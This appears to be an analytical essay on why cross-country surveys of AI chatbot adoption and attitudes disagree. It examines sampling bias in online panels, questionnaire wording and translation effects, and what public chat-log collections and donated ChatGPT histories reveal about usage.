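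Melbourne Business School adds that the differences remain after controlling for age and education, so panel members in emerging economies do not report more AI use only because more of them are young graduates. But controlling for education only compares Nigerian graduates on a panel with, for example, British graduates on a panel. Nigerian graduates who never joined a panel may use AI much less. The figures for work also cover only employees, while a large share of workers in Nigeria and India are self-employed, including farmers and traders.

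### Surveys that aim to cover everyone

The polling company Gallup has added questions on AI to its World Poll, which normally interviews random samples by telephone or in person. Between April and July 2026, Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). It plans to cover 140 countries, but the first results do not include India.

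ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), a story from the news agency EFE, reports that on average 57% of people in the 37 countries had never used AI. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, gives a median of 43% for daily use. This is almost certainly the share who had ever used AI, because the two figures add up to 100% and Begeek puts the highest daily rate in any country at 46%, in Singapore.

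Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports several of Gallup's results on attitudes as shares of adults who are aware of AI, because Gallup does not ask other adults these questions. In countries where few people have heard of AI, those who have are a select group, much like the members of an online panel. Begeek reports positive feelings about AI at 87% in Kenya. If that is a share of adults who are aware of AI, and half of Kenyan adults are, it amounts to about 44% of all adults there.

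*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 25 countries from the first half of 2025. Pew interviewed people by telephone in 13 countries, most of them rich, and face to face in ten, including India, Nigeria and Brazil. In Australia and the United States, it used panels recruited by random sampling. The survey asked how much people had heard about AI, not whether they used it. The share who had heard a lot was higher in countries with higher national income per person (correlation 0.81). Income accounts for about two-thirds of the variation between countries.

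The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries for its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025). It used the telephone in 19 countries and randomly recruited web panels in Germany and the United States. In some countries, the interviewers dialled random numbers and used quotas for age, gender and education.

| Survey | Size | How people took part | Date |
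|---|---|---|---|
| Google–Ipsos | About 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries | Online, mostly as volunteers | September–October 2025 |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | 23,532 adults in 32 countries | Online | March–April 2026 |
| Gallup | About 1,000 people in each of 37 countries | Normally by telephone or in person | April–July 2026 |
| Pew | 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus a US panel | By telephone, in person or through recruited panels | January–June 2025 |
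| UNDP | About 1,000 people in each of 21 countries | By telephone, or online in two countries | November 2024–January 2025 |

Telephone surveys also miss people, including the UNDP survey, which UNDP calls nationally representative. They cannot reach anyone without a phone, and when a family shares one, the man who owns it often answers. Quotas do not fully solve this, because an interviewer who needs fifty people with little schooling will find them among those who have a phone, a good signal and time to talk. The Indian telephone survey of vaccination was inaccurate even after it was matched to the census on education, but it was much more accurate than the Facebook survey. Telephone surveys can also include people who have never been online.

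Face-to-face interviews also leave gaps in the data. In Pew's survey, 19% of Indian respondents did not say how much they had heard about AI, perhaps because some were unsure what the question meant. Almost all respondents in rich countries answered.

### Four countries in both kinds of survey

The next table combines Pew's results with the country figures that Ipsos (2026) published for the Google survey.

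| Country | Used generative AI in the past year (Google–Ipsos) | Has heard at least a little about AI (Pew) | Knows nothing about AI tools (Google–Ipsos) | Has heard nothing about AI (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 84% | 61% | 5% | 32% |
| India | 83% | 46% | 6% | 35% |
| Brazil | 74% | 69% | 11% | 30% |
| United States | 40% | 95% | 18% | 5% |

The United States ranks last for use in the Google survey and first for awareness in Pew's, while Nigeria and India rank at the top in Google's and at the bottom in Pew's. The order is also nearly reversed across all 17 countries that appear in both surveys. The correlation between their ranks for generative AI use in the Google survey and for the share of people who had heard a lot about AI in Pew's is −0.92, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders.

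Both surveys could still be right, because Americans may hear about AI constantly and still avoid using it.

The last two columns allow a stricter test. People who have heard nothing about AI can hardly know anything about AI tools, so in any one population, the share who know nothing should be at least as large as the share who have heard nothing. The American figures fit this pattern, with 18% knowing nothing and 5% having heard nothing. But in India, only 6% of the people Ipsos surveyed said they knew nothing, while 35% of those Pew interviewed had heard nothing.

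Nine of the 17 countries pass this test, all of them rich. Italy misses by one point, and the other seven (India, Nigeria, South Africa, Mexico, Brazil, Argentina and South Korea) miss by at least 14.

South Korea's result is surprising because almost everyone there is online. Age may explain it. In Pew's survey, 52% of Koreans under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. An online panel that attracted only the more technically confident older Koreans would give a misleading result, even though the rest of that age group also has internet access.

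Rising awareness could explain the Indian figures only if the share who had heard nothing fell from 35% to 6% or less in about half a year. Ipsos began its survey about five months after Pew finished interviewing outside the United States, and awareness was probably rising. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that it had grown by the time of Pew's next survey.

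Ipsos's figure for use in India is also too high to fit Pew's results. Even if everyone who gave Pew no answer had heard of AI, the total would be 65%, below the 83% who told Ipsos they had used generative AI. Some people may use ChatGPT without thinking of it as AI, particularly as the examples in Pew's question were recognising speech and pictures. That could explain part of the 18-point gap, but probably not all of it.

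The choice of survey also changes how countries compare on attitudes. In Pew's survey, 10% of Brazilians and 10% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, and about half in each country were more concerned than excited. In the Google survey, 61% of Brazilians leaned towards excitement, compared with 33% of Americans.

Pew let people say they were equally excited and concerned, while Ipsos made them choose between the two. But even if every Brazilian who gave Pew the middle answer, or no answer, had leaned towards excitement, the excited share would still be only 52%. The Brazilians on the panels were probably more enthusiastic about AI than Brazilians in general.

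### Why the errors do not cancel

It may seem that errors matter less in comparisons, since online panels attract keen technology users everywhere. But errors cancel only when they are equal:

measured gap between A and B = true gap + (bias in A − bias in B)

In rich countries, most adults are online, and panel members can include pensioners and people with little schooling. In poorer countries, the people on panels are a smaller and more select minority, so both parts of the coverage formula grow. More people are missing, and they differ more from those who take part. The errors can then be large enough to reverse the order of two countries, as in this invented example:

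| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adults who resemble the panel's members | 90% | 25% |
| Share of those adults who use chatbots | 45% | 80% |
| Share of other adults who use chatbots | 5% | 10% |
| True adoption rate | 41% | 27.5% |
| Panel's estimate | 45% | 80% |
| Bias | 4 points | 52.5 points |

The rich country is ahead by 13.5 points, but the panels put the poor country ahead by 35. Ipsos gives an uncertainty of about 5 points either way for its country estimates, but this does not cover errors of this kind.

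How much time people spend online matters as well as whether they have access. Pew Research Center's *AI awareness around the world* reports that in every country surveyed, people who are online almost constantly were more likely than others to have heard a lot about AI. In Poland, 68% of them had, compared with 26% of others. The national figure was 34%, which implies that only about a fifth of Poles are online almost constantly. A panel made up entirely of such people would double the estimate of awareness. In a country where half of adults were constantly online, the same kind of panel would exaggerate awareness much less.

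Weighting corrects only some of this bias. Ipsos could not weight by education in every country, so the correction varied between countries.

### Do Indians really use AI less than Americans?

Evidence that a ranking of countries is unreliable does not show what the correct ranking is. Pew's figures on awareness of AI cannot determine how countries rank by use, since 95% of Americans had heard of AI but far fewer had used it.

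The evidence is best for India. IAMAI and Kantar estimate that 62% of Indians are online. If the Google survey were right about those people, and nobody offline used generative AI, the national rate would be about 51%. That is still above the American 40%, so leaving out offline people cannot explain the whole reversal. But IAMAI and Kantar's household survey found far less use among people who are online, and it implies that only about 30% of all Indians had used an AI feature of any kind in 2025. Use of generative AI must have been lower still, so India was very probably behind the United States.

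We have no comparable household survey for Nigeria or Brazil, but we can calculate how narrow their panels would have to be for the national rates to fall below 40%. If each panel accurately describes part of the country's adults and nobody else uses generative AI, that part would have to be less than 48% of adults in Nigeria and less than 54% in Brazil. A panel that narrow is easy to believe in Nigeria but less likely in Brazil, where most people are online, so Brazil may really have been ahead of the United States.

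Other evidence suggests that AI use is generally higher in rich countries. Microsoft estimates that 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North use AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South, and that use is highest in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore (凤凰网, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026).

Those two countries also rank high in the Google survey, at 85% and 71%, and Singapore had the most daily users in Gallup's. Both are rich and well connected, so an online panel leaves out fewer people, and their high rankings are more believable than Nigeria's or India's.

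A company that sells an app to Indians who already shop and bank online may still learn more from the Ipsos surveys than from a national average. The evidence also does not rule out that well-connected Indians are keener on AI than similar Americans. To test this, researchers would have to recruit both groups in the same way and compare people with similar education, income and internet use.

### A British sample with the same problem

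Online panels can also exaggerate adoption within a rich country. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults on Prolific in December 2025 and found that 92.7% had used a chatbot. They cite two other British surveys with much lower figures. A BBC and Ipsos survey published in February 2026 found 58%, and a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found 40%.

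Enock and Margetts describe their sample as nationally representative, and Prolific matched it to the population by age, gender and region. But 59% of respondents had a degree, and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. Enock and Margetts acknowledge that people on Prolific are probably more familiar with AI than the general public, and that the overall rates of use in their survey are unlikely to represent the country.

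If the BBC's 58% is right, chatbot users were about nine times as likely as non-users to end up in the Prolific sample. The Google survey found that 56% of people in Britain had used generative AI in the past year. This is close to the BBC figure, which suggests that Ipsos' British panels are much less skewed than Prolific. The evidence is weak, though, because Ipsos carried out both surveys and they may share errors.

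In the Google survey, 56% of British respondents had used a chatbot in the past year, which put Britain in joint 14th place out of 21 countries. In the Prolific survey, 92.7% had used one at some point, a figure that would have put Britain first, ahead of Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. The difference in time period probably explains little of the gap, because few people who have tried a chatbot are likely to have last used one more than a year ago. A country's position can therefore depend heavily on which panel a researcher chooses, even where nearly everyone is online.

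Weighting the Prolific sample by education would not bring its estimate close to the others. All but 7.3% of respondents reported having used a chatbot. Even if none of that 7.3% had a degree, about 82% of the respondents without degrees would still be users, so the weighted figure could not fall below that. Weighting by digital skills might work better, but respondents rated their own skills in this survey, and researchers would need a reliable national figure based on the same question.

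Enock and Margetts argue that their results are better evidence of how existing users behave, and a comparison with the BBC survey partly supports them. About 68% of everyone in the Prolific sample used a chatbot at least weekly, compared with 35% in the BBC survey. Among people who had ever used one, the shares were 73% and about 60%. Limiting the comparison to users therefore narrows the gap from 33 points to about 13, though people on Prolific still appear to be heavier users than others.

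Enock and Margetts found that 31% of weekly users had used chatbots for personal or emotional support. Because this figure covers only weekly users, it is less affected by the shortage of non-users and occasional users on Prolific. It could still be wrong if weekly users who take paid surveys differ from other weekly users in how often they are alone or how readily they discuss their problems with a chatbot.

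## What the wording and language of a questionnaire change

Even a perfectly drawn sample can give misleading results if people understand the questions differently. This problem is separate from sampling bias, but the two are hard to tell apart in international surveys because adding a country usually means adding a language as well as new respondents. A study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support has both problems.

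### Emotional support in seven countries

Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbots to Confidants*, surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries in November 2025, using an online panel from the survey company Qualtrics. Qualtrics' software translated the English questionnaire into Spanish, French, Italian, German and Dutch, and native speakers checked the translations. The questionnaire's introduction defined emotional support as using tools such as ChatGPT to manage stress, process emotions or reflect on oneself. A single question then identified people who had used chatbots this way, and only they rated the chatbots.

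| Country | Users | Non-users | Share who are users | Share of sample aged 25–34 | Users' average trust score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 184 | 128 | 59% | 45% | 4.30 |
| Spain | 200 | 208 | 49% | 18% | 3.60 |
| United States | 184 | 401 | 31% | 13% | 4.14 |
| Italy | 198 | 480 | 29% | 13% | 3.63 |
| Germany | 192 | 590 | 25% | 9% | 3.65 |
| Netherlands | 195 | 741 | 21% | 9% | 3.49 |
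| France | 190 | 750 | 20% | 12% | 3.67 |

British and American users also saw more benefits and were keener to continue using chatbots. The researchers conclude that attitudes differ between English-speaking countries and continental Europe. Adoption does not follow the same pattern, since the American rate is close to Italy's and well below Spain's.

The number of users is nearly the same in every country, while the number of non-users varies from 128 to 750. The researchers had set a quota of 200 people per country, and they seem to have kept recruiting until about 200 users had answered. If so, each country's adoption rate depends on how many non-users the panel supplied before that point. The people it supplied also differed greatly between countries.

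In the British sample, 84% of people aged 25 to 34 had used a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. The Dutch figures were 52% and 6%. If the British sample had had the same age mix as the Dutch one, with the same rate in each age group, British adoption would have been 34% instead of 59%, and the gap between the two countries would have been 13 points instead of 38. The difference in age mix therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gap, and differences in education and social status may account for some of the rest.

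Another British survey supports the lower figure. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that 33% of a census-matched sample of 2,028 people had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. That question also covered companionship and social interaction, so the close match with 34% is partly coincidence.

### What people count as emotional support

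The filter question may also have included people whose use had little to do with emotions. Amat-Lefort and colleagues invited users to paste their most recent message seeking emotional support, and 731 responded. Of these, 213 gave filler text, a refusal or something similar. Among the other 518, only 267 (52%) wrote about mental wellbeing or relationships. The rest asked about physical health, productivity or general knowledge. Some may have pasted whatever message was easiest to find, but others probably understood "emotional support" very broadly.

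Amat-Lefort and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of seeking support from a chatbot may vary between languages, and that some people may not admit to doing so. They suggest that Britain's rate is high because stigma around mental health care makes a chatbot that cannot judge people more attractive. Possible underreporting weakens this explanation, since stigma could also make people less willing to report such use. They also note that stigma has fallen in Spain, which has the second-highest rate.

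They tested their questionnaire on 20 experts, including specialists in survey methods and language technology. Ordinary respondents may have different problems with it. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe 48 test interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025, before Gallup added questions about AI to its World Poll. Interviewers asked AI users and non-users what they thought the draft questions meant and how they arrived at their answers.

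Most interviewees took "AI" to mean chatbots and left out search tools and smart home devices. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as a name for AI in general, so a survey that asks about ChatGPT may also count people who use only Gemini. Gallup tried defining AI as technology that lets computers do things that usually require human thinking, but this confused people more than it helped. The final version lists common uses, such as writing text and creating images, and names tools familiar in each country. Changing the examples makes the question easier to understand, but people in different countries then answer slightly different questions. Gallup plans to check whether the results are comparable.

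Gallup split its "daily" use category because people who used AI once a day differed strongly from those who used it many times a day, both in what they did with it and in how they felt about it. The 85% of Khona's respondents who used ChatGPT daily may likewise include people who ask it for one recipe a day and people who work with it for hours.

Interviewees also resisted choosing between "hopeful" and "worried". One Indian woman described herself as "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup replaced the choice with separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling. The Google survey had also made respondents choose between excitement and concern, which may have hidden many mixed feelings.

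With about a dozen people per country, these interviews can reveal a misunderstanding but not how common it is.

### Trust scores and response styles

Amat-Lefort and colleagues knew that their national samples differed, so they used a statistical model to separate the effect of country from that of age, education, religion and other traits. The model predicts how far up the scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" a user's answer will be:

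log-odds of answering above a given point = effect of personal traits + effect of country − threshold for that point

For trust, the country effect was +0.81 in Britain and −0.54 in the Netherlands, a difference of 1.35. So the odds of a higher answer were about 3.9 times as great (*e* to the power 1.35) for a British user as for a Dutch user with the same traits.

The researchers also report that country accounts for 6.1% of the variance in trust, and between 4% and 5% for the other two attitudes. These percentages cannot support their inference that demographic traits matter more than country. The 6.1% is the variance between countries (0.214) divided by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance between individuals, which is always 3.29 in this kind of model. Neither variance includes the effects of age, education and social status, so the other 94% is differences between people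 that the model does not explain.

The country effect also includes anything else that differs between the national samples, such as response style, which is a tendency to answer in a certain way regardless of the question. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) distinguishes tendencies to agree, disagree, choose the ends of a scale and choose the middle. If British and Dutch users trusted ChatGPT equally, but the British ticked "strongly agree" where the Dutch ticked "agree", Britain would score one point higher. Adjusting for age or education would not remove the difference.

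However, known response styles do not fit the results well. In a 26-country study that Harzing summarises, people in southern Europe tended to agree with survey statements more than people in northern and western Europe. If this explained the trust scores, Spain and Italy should have scored high and Britain should have been close to the Netherlands. In *Rating versus ranking*, Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009) found that British business students rated the importance of job features much as Dutch students did, and quite differently from Americans. A stronger tendency to agree may therefore have raised the American trust score, but it is unlikely to explain the British one.

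Translation is another possible cause, because only the British and Americans answered the original English questions. Harzing and colleagues cite a study that measured the strength of "good" at 74 and "very good" at 87 in English, but their Japanese equivalents at 91 and 101. A Japanese respondent might therefore need a more favourable opinion to choose "good" than an English speaker needs to choose "very good". But translation would explain the lower scores on the continent only if it shifted answers in the same direction in all five languages. Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest instead that chatbots may work better in English, in which case the difference in trust would be real.

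### Testing whether questions are equivalent

Researchers can check statistically whether a set of questions works in the same way in each country. They look for two properties in particular:

- **Metric equivalence:** a given change in the underlying attitude changes the answers by the same amount everywhere.
- **Scalar equivalence:** in addition, people with the same attitude give the same answers on average, wherever they live.

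Comparing countries' average scores requires scalar equivalence. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of support for military AI, found metric but not scalar equivalence when it treated all its questions as one scale. It could therefore compare what predicts support in each country, but advises caution about comparing the averages.

Translation can cause the same problem within a country. *Life satisfaction around the world* compares language versions of a life-satisfaction questionnaire within six countries. The versions did not fully achieve scalar equivalence in any of the six, although they came close in Canada, China and India.

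Amat-Lefort and colleagues compare average scores without reporting such a test. Passing one would not prove that a higher average reflects a more favourable attitude, because a habit of agreeing more with every statement can raise scores in the same way.

### The same questions in English and in the students' own languages

Using English everywhere would avoid translation, but it can also change the answers. *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?* (Harzing, 2005) tested this with 3,419 university students in 24 countries. Half the students in each country received a questionnaire in English and half in their own language. They could not choose the language, and in most countries both versions went to students in the same class. The 68 questions covered cultural values, the ideal job and reasons for choosing courses.

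For each question, Harzing calculated an *F*-value, adjusted for age, sex and how often students read English. The *F*-value is higher when differences between countries are larger relative to differences among students within each country. Countries differed more in the native-language version on 64 of the 68 questions, and the difference between versions was statistically significant for 58 of those. For the statement that people should work hard and sacrifice enjoyment to accomplish important things, the *F*-value was 19.1 in the students' own languages and 3.4 in English.

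One possible reason is that people adjust their answers to the culture they associate with a language. Another is that they choose safer, more neutral answers when they are unsure of the wording. Harzing and colleagues favour the second explanation more than the earlier study did, citing evidence that people with better English choose the middle of the scale less often.

The extra variation in the native-language answers may not all reflect real differences between countries. Each country with its own language had its own translation, and small differences in wording could have affected the answers. Harzing had a second person translate each version back into English to catch errors, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

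The language of a questionnaire may affect answers about opinions more than answers about practical matters. In an earlier analysis of 14 countries, *Does Language Influence Response Styles?* (Harzing, 2004) compared the two language versions within each country. The answers differed significantly in 41 of 85 comparisons about values and ideal jobs, but in only 5 of 21 about choosing courses. Language may therefore affect answers about trusting chatbots more than answers about having used them.

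The format of the questions may also matter. In the 2009 study, which covered 16 countries, using English reduced the *F*-values by an average of 46% on five-point scales and 32% on seven-point scales. The five-point answers came from undergraduates and the seven-point answers from older MBA students, so the scale may not be the only reason for the difference. The MBA students also ranked their three preferred solutions to problems at work. Ranking prevents people from agreeing with everything, but it cannot measure overall enthusiasm. A survey could use ranking to find out whether people trust chatbots more with health than with money, but not whether Indians trust them more than Germans do.

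### Excluding people and changing their answers

An English-only survey excludes people who cannot read English and may change the answers of those who can. Harzing's experiment measured only the change in answers, because students in both groups were expected to be able to answer in English.

*Linguistic Minorities in a Health Survey* examines the effect of excluding people interviewed in languages other than English, using a 2003 California survey offered in several languages. Although 88.3% of the interviews were in English, leaving out the rest would have changed the estimates considerably. Adding the Spanish interviews to the English ones could remove the difference in the overall estimates, but not in those for Asian respondents.

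The two effects can work in opposite directions. Suppose that 30% of a country's adults read English, and that a survey asks whether they trust chatbots:

| Who answers, and in which language | Share who trust chatbots |
|---|---|
| English readers, in their own language | 60% |
| Other adults, in their own language | 40% |
| All adults, in their own language | 46% |
| English readers, in English | 52% |

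An English-only survey would find 52%, 6 points above the 46% for all adults. Excluding adults who can't answer in English raises the figure by 14 points, from 46% to 60%, and having the rest answer in English lowers it by 8, from 60% to 52%. In another country, the two effects might push the figure in the same direction instead of partly cancelling.

To measure both the effect of language and the effect of excluding people who can't read English, researchers would have to recruit people regardless of whether they know English and test how well they read it. They would then randomly give English readers the questionnaire in either English or their own language, and give everyone else the version in their own language. Comparing the two groups of English readers would show how language changes answers. Among people who answered in their own language, comparing English readers with the whole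 sample would show the effect of exclusion. Khona's English form could not have supported either comparison.

Letting people choose their language is fairer but does not isolate the effect of language. *Language choices in surveys* cites evidence that attitudes in English–Spanish surveys differ with the language of the interview, but people who choose English may already differ from those who choose Spanish. Comparing native with non-native speakers has a similar weakness. *Language proficiency among respondents* (2019) reports that non-native speakers more often chose the first option or gave the same answer to a whole block of questions. Unfamiliar wording may have caused this, but so may differences in schooling or survey experience.

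## Public chat collections and donated histories compared

Researchers can avoid faulty memories and misunderstood questions by reading conversation logs, which record what users typed and what the chatbot answered. But they can only read logs that someone shares with them. Some researchers have run a free chatbot and published what its visitors typed, while others have paid users to donate their own histories. In one comparison of Indian users, programming made up 34% of conversations on a free chatbot page and 8% of those in donated histories.

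### Two free chatbot sites

To build the WildChat collection, Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, which ChatGPT then offered only to paying subscribers. Anyone could use them free and without an account after agreeing twice to let the researchers publish the conversations.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of conversations from a site for trying out language models. Visitors could talk to one of 25 models or compare two side by side, and the researchers regularly published rankings of the models to keep people interested. Almost half of the conversations were with one version of Vicuna, the site's default model. Only about 1.5% were with GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4, so the collection contains little evidence about how people use ChatGPT.

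| | WildChat, first release | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April 2023 to April 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Internet addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Share of exchanges in English | 53% | 78% |

Chinese (13%) and Russian (12%) were the next most common languages in WildChat. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, so WildChat's free page probably attracted people who could not easily use ChatGPT itself. WildChat's mix of languages therefore partly reflects where ChatGPT was unavailable.

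Both teams warn that their users were unusual. Zheng and colleagues say most of their users were hobbyists and researchers testing the latest models, and that some visitors may have used scripts to submit prompts in bulk. Zhao and colleagues think most of their users worked with computers, and note that people shared the link on Reddit. They add that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that requires registration. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5% of their users' messages as toxic, and most of the messages OpenAI's filter flagged were sexual.

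In a sample of 1,000 English conversations from Zhao and colleagues' collection, 62% began with a request for creative writing or help with writing. Only 6.7% began with a coding question, although the researchers had expected many because of their users' background. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, most questions in a sample of English conversations were about coding and software. Both sites were free and open to anyone in the same year, but people used them quite differently.

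### Old conversations in new studies

Both collections mostly show how people used the models of 2023 and early 2024. Researchers still use them because anyone can download the full text, which chatbot companies do not publish. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) uses WildChat to study how people develop their ways of using chatbots. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a later WildChat release with 4.8 million conversations to repeat an analysis of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, whose conversations are not public. The paper keeps only conversations from before September 2024 because the later data contain huge spikes in activity that do not look like ordinary conversation.

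Some researchers narrow the collections further by language. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts from WildChat's 478,498 English conversations and so leaves out 54% of the collection. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) keeps 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M because its list of hostile words is in English. These studies are better evidence that a kind of failure or hostility occurs than of how common it is today. They contain no evidence about people who write in Hindi or Portuguese.

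### Histories from 1,252 people in four countries

In data donation, users export their own conversation history and give it to researchers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited active ChatGPT users through the crowdworking site Clickworker between December 2025 and February 2026. A program on each participant's device removed names and contact details before the upload. The 1,252 donors supplied 202,590 conversations, some from as early as December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Of the donors, 557 were in India, 246 in Brazil, 243 in Nigeria and 206 in Pakistan.

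Unlike WildChat's users, donors had presumably written most of their messages without expecting researchers to read them. Donors also stated their own age and gender, whereas in its reports on ChatGPT use, OpenAI infers gender from names, which is unreliable for many Indian names.

In the spring 2026 version of their paper, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted the conversations using OpenAI's list of topics and compared the results with the company's global averages:

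| Category | OpenAI, worldwide | Donated histories |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 28.8% |
| Seeking information | 18% | 22.0% |
| Writing | 19% | 21.5% |
| Technical help | 14% | 8.5% |
| Multimedia | 7% | 5.0% |
| Self-expression | 5% | 3.9% |
| Other or unknown | 8% | 10.2% |

The largest difference is in technical help, which covers programming, mathematics and similar tasks. Some of it may come from the method of counting, because OpenAI classified individual messages, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave each conversation a single topic. If technical conversations contained 75% more messages than others, 8.5% of conversations would account for 14% of messages, and the difference would disappear. People may well send more messages when fixing a program than when asking for a recipe.

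Personal conversations were the majority in every country, at 64% in Brazil, 62% in India and 55% in both Nigeria and Pakistan. Across all four, work accounted for 21% and coursework for 20%. One of the researchers classified 194 conversations without seeing the software's labels, and the two sets of labels matched for 88% of them. The software's most common mistake was to label personal conversations as work, so the true personal share may be slightly higher.

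Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report the share of English for three types of conversation but give no overall share for each language. In India, English accounted for 89% of conversations in which people asked ChatGPT to carry out a task and 69% of those in which they shared feelings or personal reflections. Requests for information fell in between, so English made up between 69% and 89% of all classified Indian conversations. The English shares of task and expressive conversations were 96% and 85% in Nigeria, and 87% and 74% in Pakistan. In Brazil, Portuguese accounted for 85% of task conversations and 76% of expressive ones.

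These figures are rough because the software often misidentifies Hindi and Urdu written in the Roman alphabet. The differences mostly reflect subject matter. Within a typical topic, the share of conversations in the country's main language was less than one percentage point lower for expressive conversations than for others. A study that kept only English conversations would still lose a larger share of personal conversations than of others.

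### What a fixed list of topics can hide

OpenAI's list groups 24 topics into seven broad categories. One of these, practical guidance, includes both questions about a rash and questions about how to pray. It made up between 27.5% and 29.5% of conversations in all four countries, but such similar shares can hide differences in what people asked about. Even a perfect random sample of users would not reveal those differences if conversations were sorted only into the broad categories.

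Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore also used software to find topics in the conversations themselves. The software turned the opening of each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped similar conversations into 500 small clusters per country, and merged these into 36 topics in Brazil, 45 in Nigeria, 50 in India and 53 in Pakistan. One language model generated names for the topics, and a second model and the researchers checked them.

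Health was the largest topic in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%), while Urdu–English translation was the largest in Pakistan (7.2%). Creative writing was the largest in Nigeria, followed by current affairs. Religious topics appeared in Nigeria and Pakistan, advice on earning money online ranked high in India and Pakistan, and self-reflection was prominent in Brazil. When the researchers combined related topics, health made up 17% of conversations in Brazil and 7% in Pakistan, a difference that is not visible in the figures for practical guidance.

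OpenAI's full list of 24 topics captures some of this. It has a topic for health, fitness, beauty and self-care, which made up 7.7% of Brazilian conversations, and one for translation, which made up 6.3% of Pakistani conversations. A company would reveal more by publishing all 24 topics than by publishing only the seven categories. But the list has no topic for religion or for earning money online.

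Open lists have their own weaknesses. The study's summary of themes puts religion at 0% in India and Brazil because no topic there received a religious name, yet Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe a Brazilian who pasted in a verse of scripture and asked for an explanation. In Nigeria, the religion topic's full name is "Religion, Literature & Philosophy", so its share may include questions about novels. Countries are also harder to compare when they have different numbers of topics, because a subject split into three small topics may not appear among the largest.

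Companies could also publish open lists. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used a similar method on a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, without human reviewers having to read them. They found that conversations in Japanese dealt with elder care and ageing unusually often.

Changing how conversations are classified can also change a measured trend. In the spring version of the four-country study, the share of conversations in which users delegated a task rose from below 20% in early 2023 to 30–35% by late 2025. In the September version, the share did not grow. Both versions used the same conversations, but for the September version the researchers switched to another model, classified each message separately and changed one of the definitions.

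The September version instead reports growth in conversations where people express themselves, which reached about a fifth of the total. In the check against human labels, only 35% of the conversations the software classified as expressive actually were, and it identified 78% of all expressive conversations. If both rates held across all the conversations studied, the true share would be 0.20 × 0.35 ÷ 0.78, or about 9%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat their reported figure of a fifth as an upper bound.

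### Does WildChat overstate programming?

The spring version also has an appendix, dropped from the September version, that compares the donated histories with the larger WildChat release. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied the same topic classifier to both, but included only WildChat users with at least ten conversations.

| Topic and country | WildChat | Donated histories |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, India | 34.4% | 7.6% |
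| Programming, Brazil | 17.3% | 2.4% |
| Specific information, India | 7.0% | 19.6% |
| Specific information, Brazil | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Programming was about 4.5 times as common in WildChat as in the donated histories for India, and about 7 times as common for Brazil. The researchers conclude that collections like WildChat systematically overstate programming by a factor of 4 to 7.

That conclusion is too broad because the comparison covers only two countries, and India had the highest share of programming among the 20 WildChat countries in the appendix. Across all 20, technical help averaged about 17%, not far above OpenAI's global figure of 14%. In Britain, fiction writing made up 40% of conversations, and in Japan, multimedia requests, mostly for images, made up half. The free page seems to have attracted programmers in India and fiction writers in Britain, so dividing every country's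 programming share by five would not correct the bias.

A few very active users may also have shaped some national results. In Vietnam, 258 users accounted for 59,186 of 75,220 conversations, an average of about 229 each. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring such collections, finds a distinct group of WildChat conversations that produce prompts for the image generator Midjourney. If a handful of people or scripts sent most of these, the collection reflects their habits rather than those of a country.

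### People, dates and countries

The table compares donors with WildChat users within India and within Brazil, so differences between countries cannot explain the gaps. Those differences would matter in a comparison of the donors with all of WildChat, because the United States, Russia and China supplied 47% of the data in its first release and none of the donors lived in those countries. There is no comparison for Pakistan or Nigeria because neither was among the 20 countries.

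India's high share of programming seems to reflect a real difference between countries. It was the highest both among the 20 WildChat countries and among the four in the donation study. Because the two samples are so different, their agreement is good evidence that Indians use ChatGPT for programming more than Brazilians do. The size of the difference is less certain, since India's share was twice Brazil's in WildChat and three times Brazil's in the donated histories.

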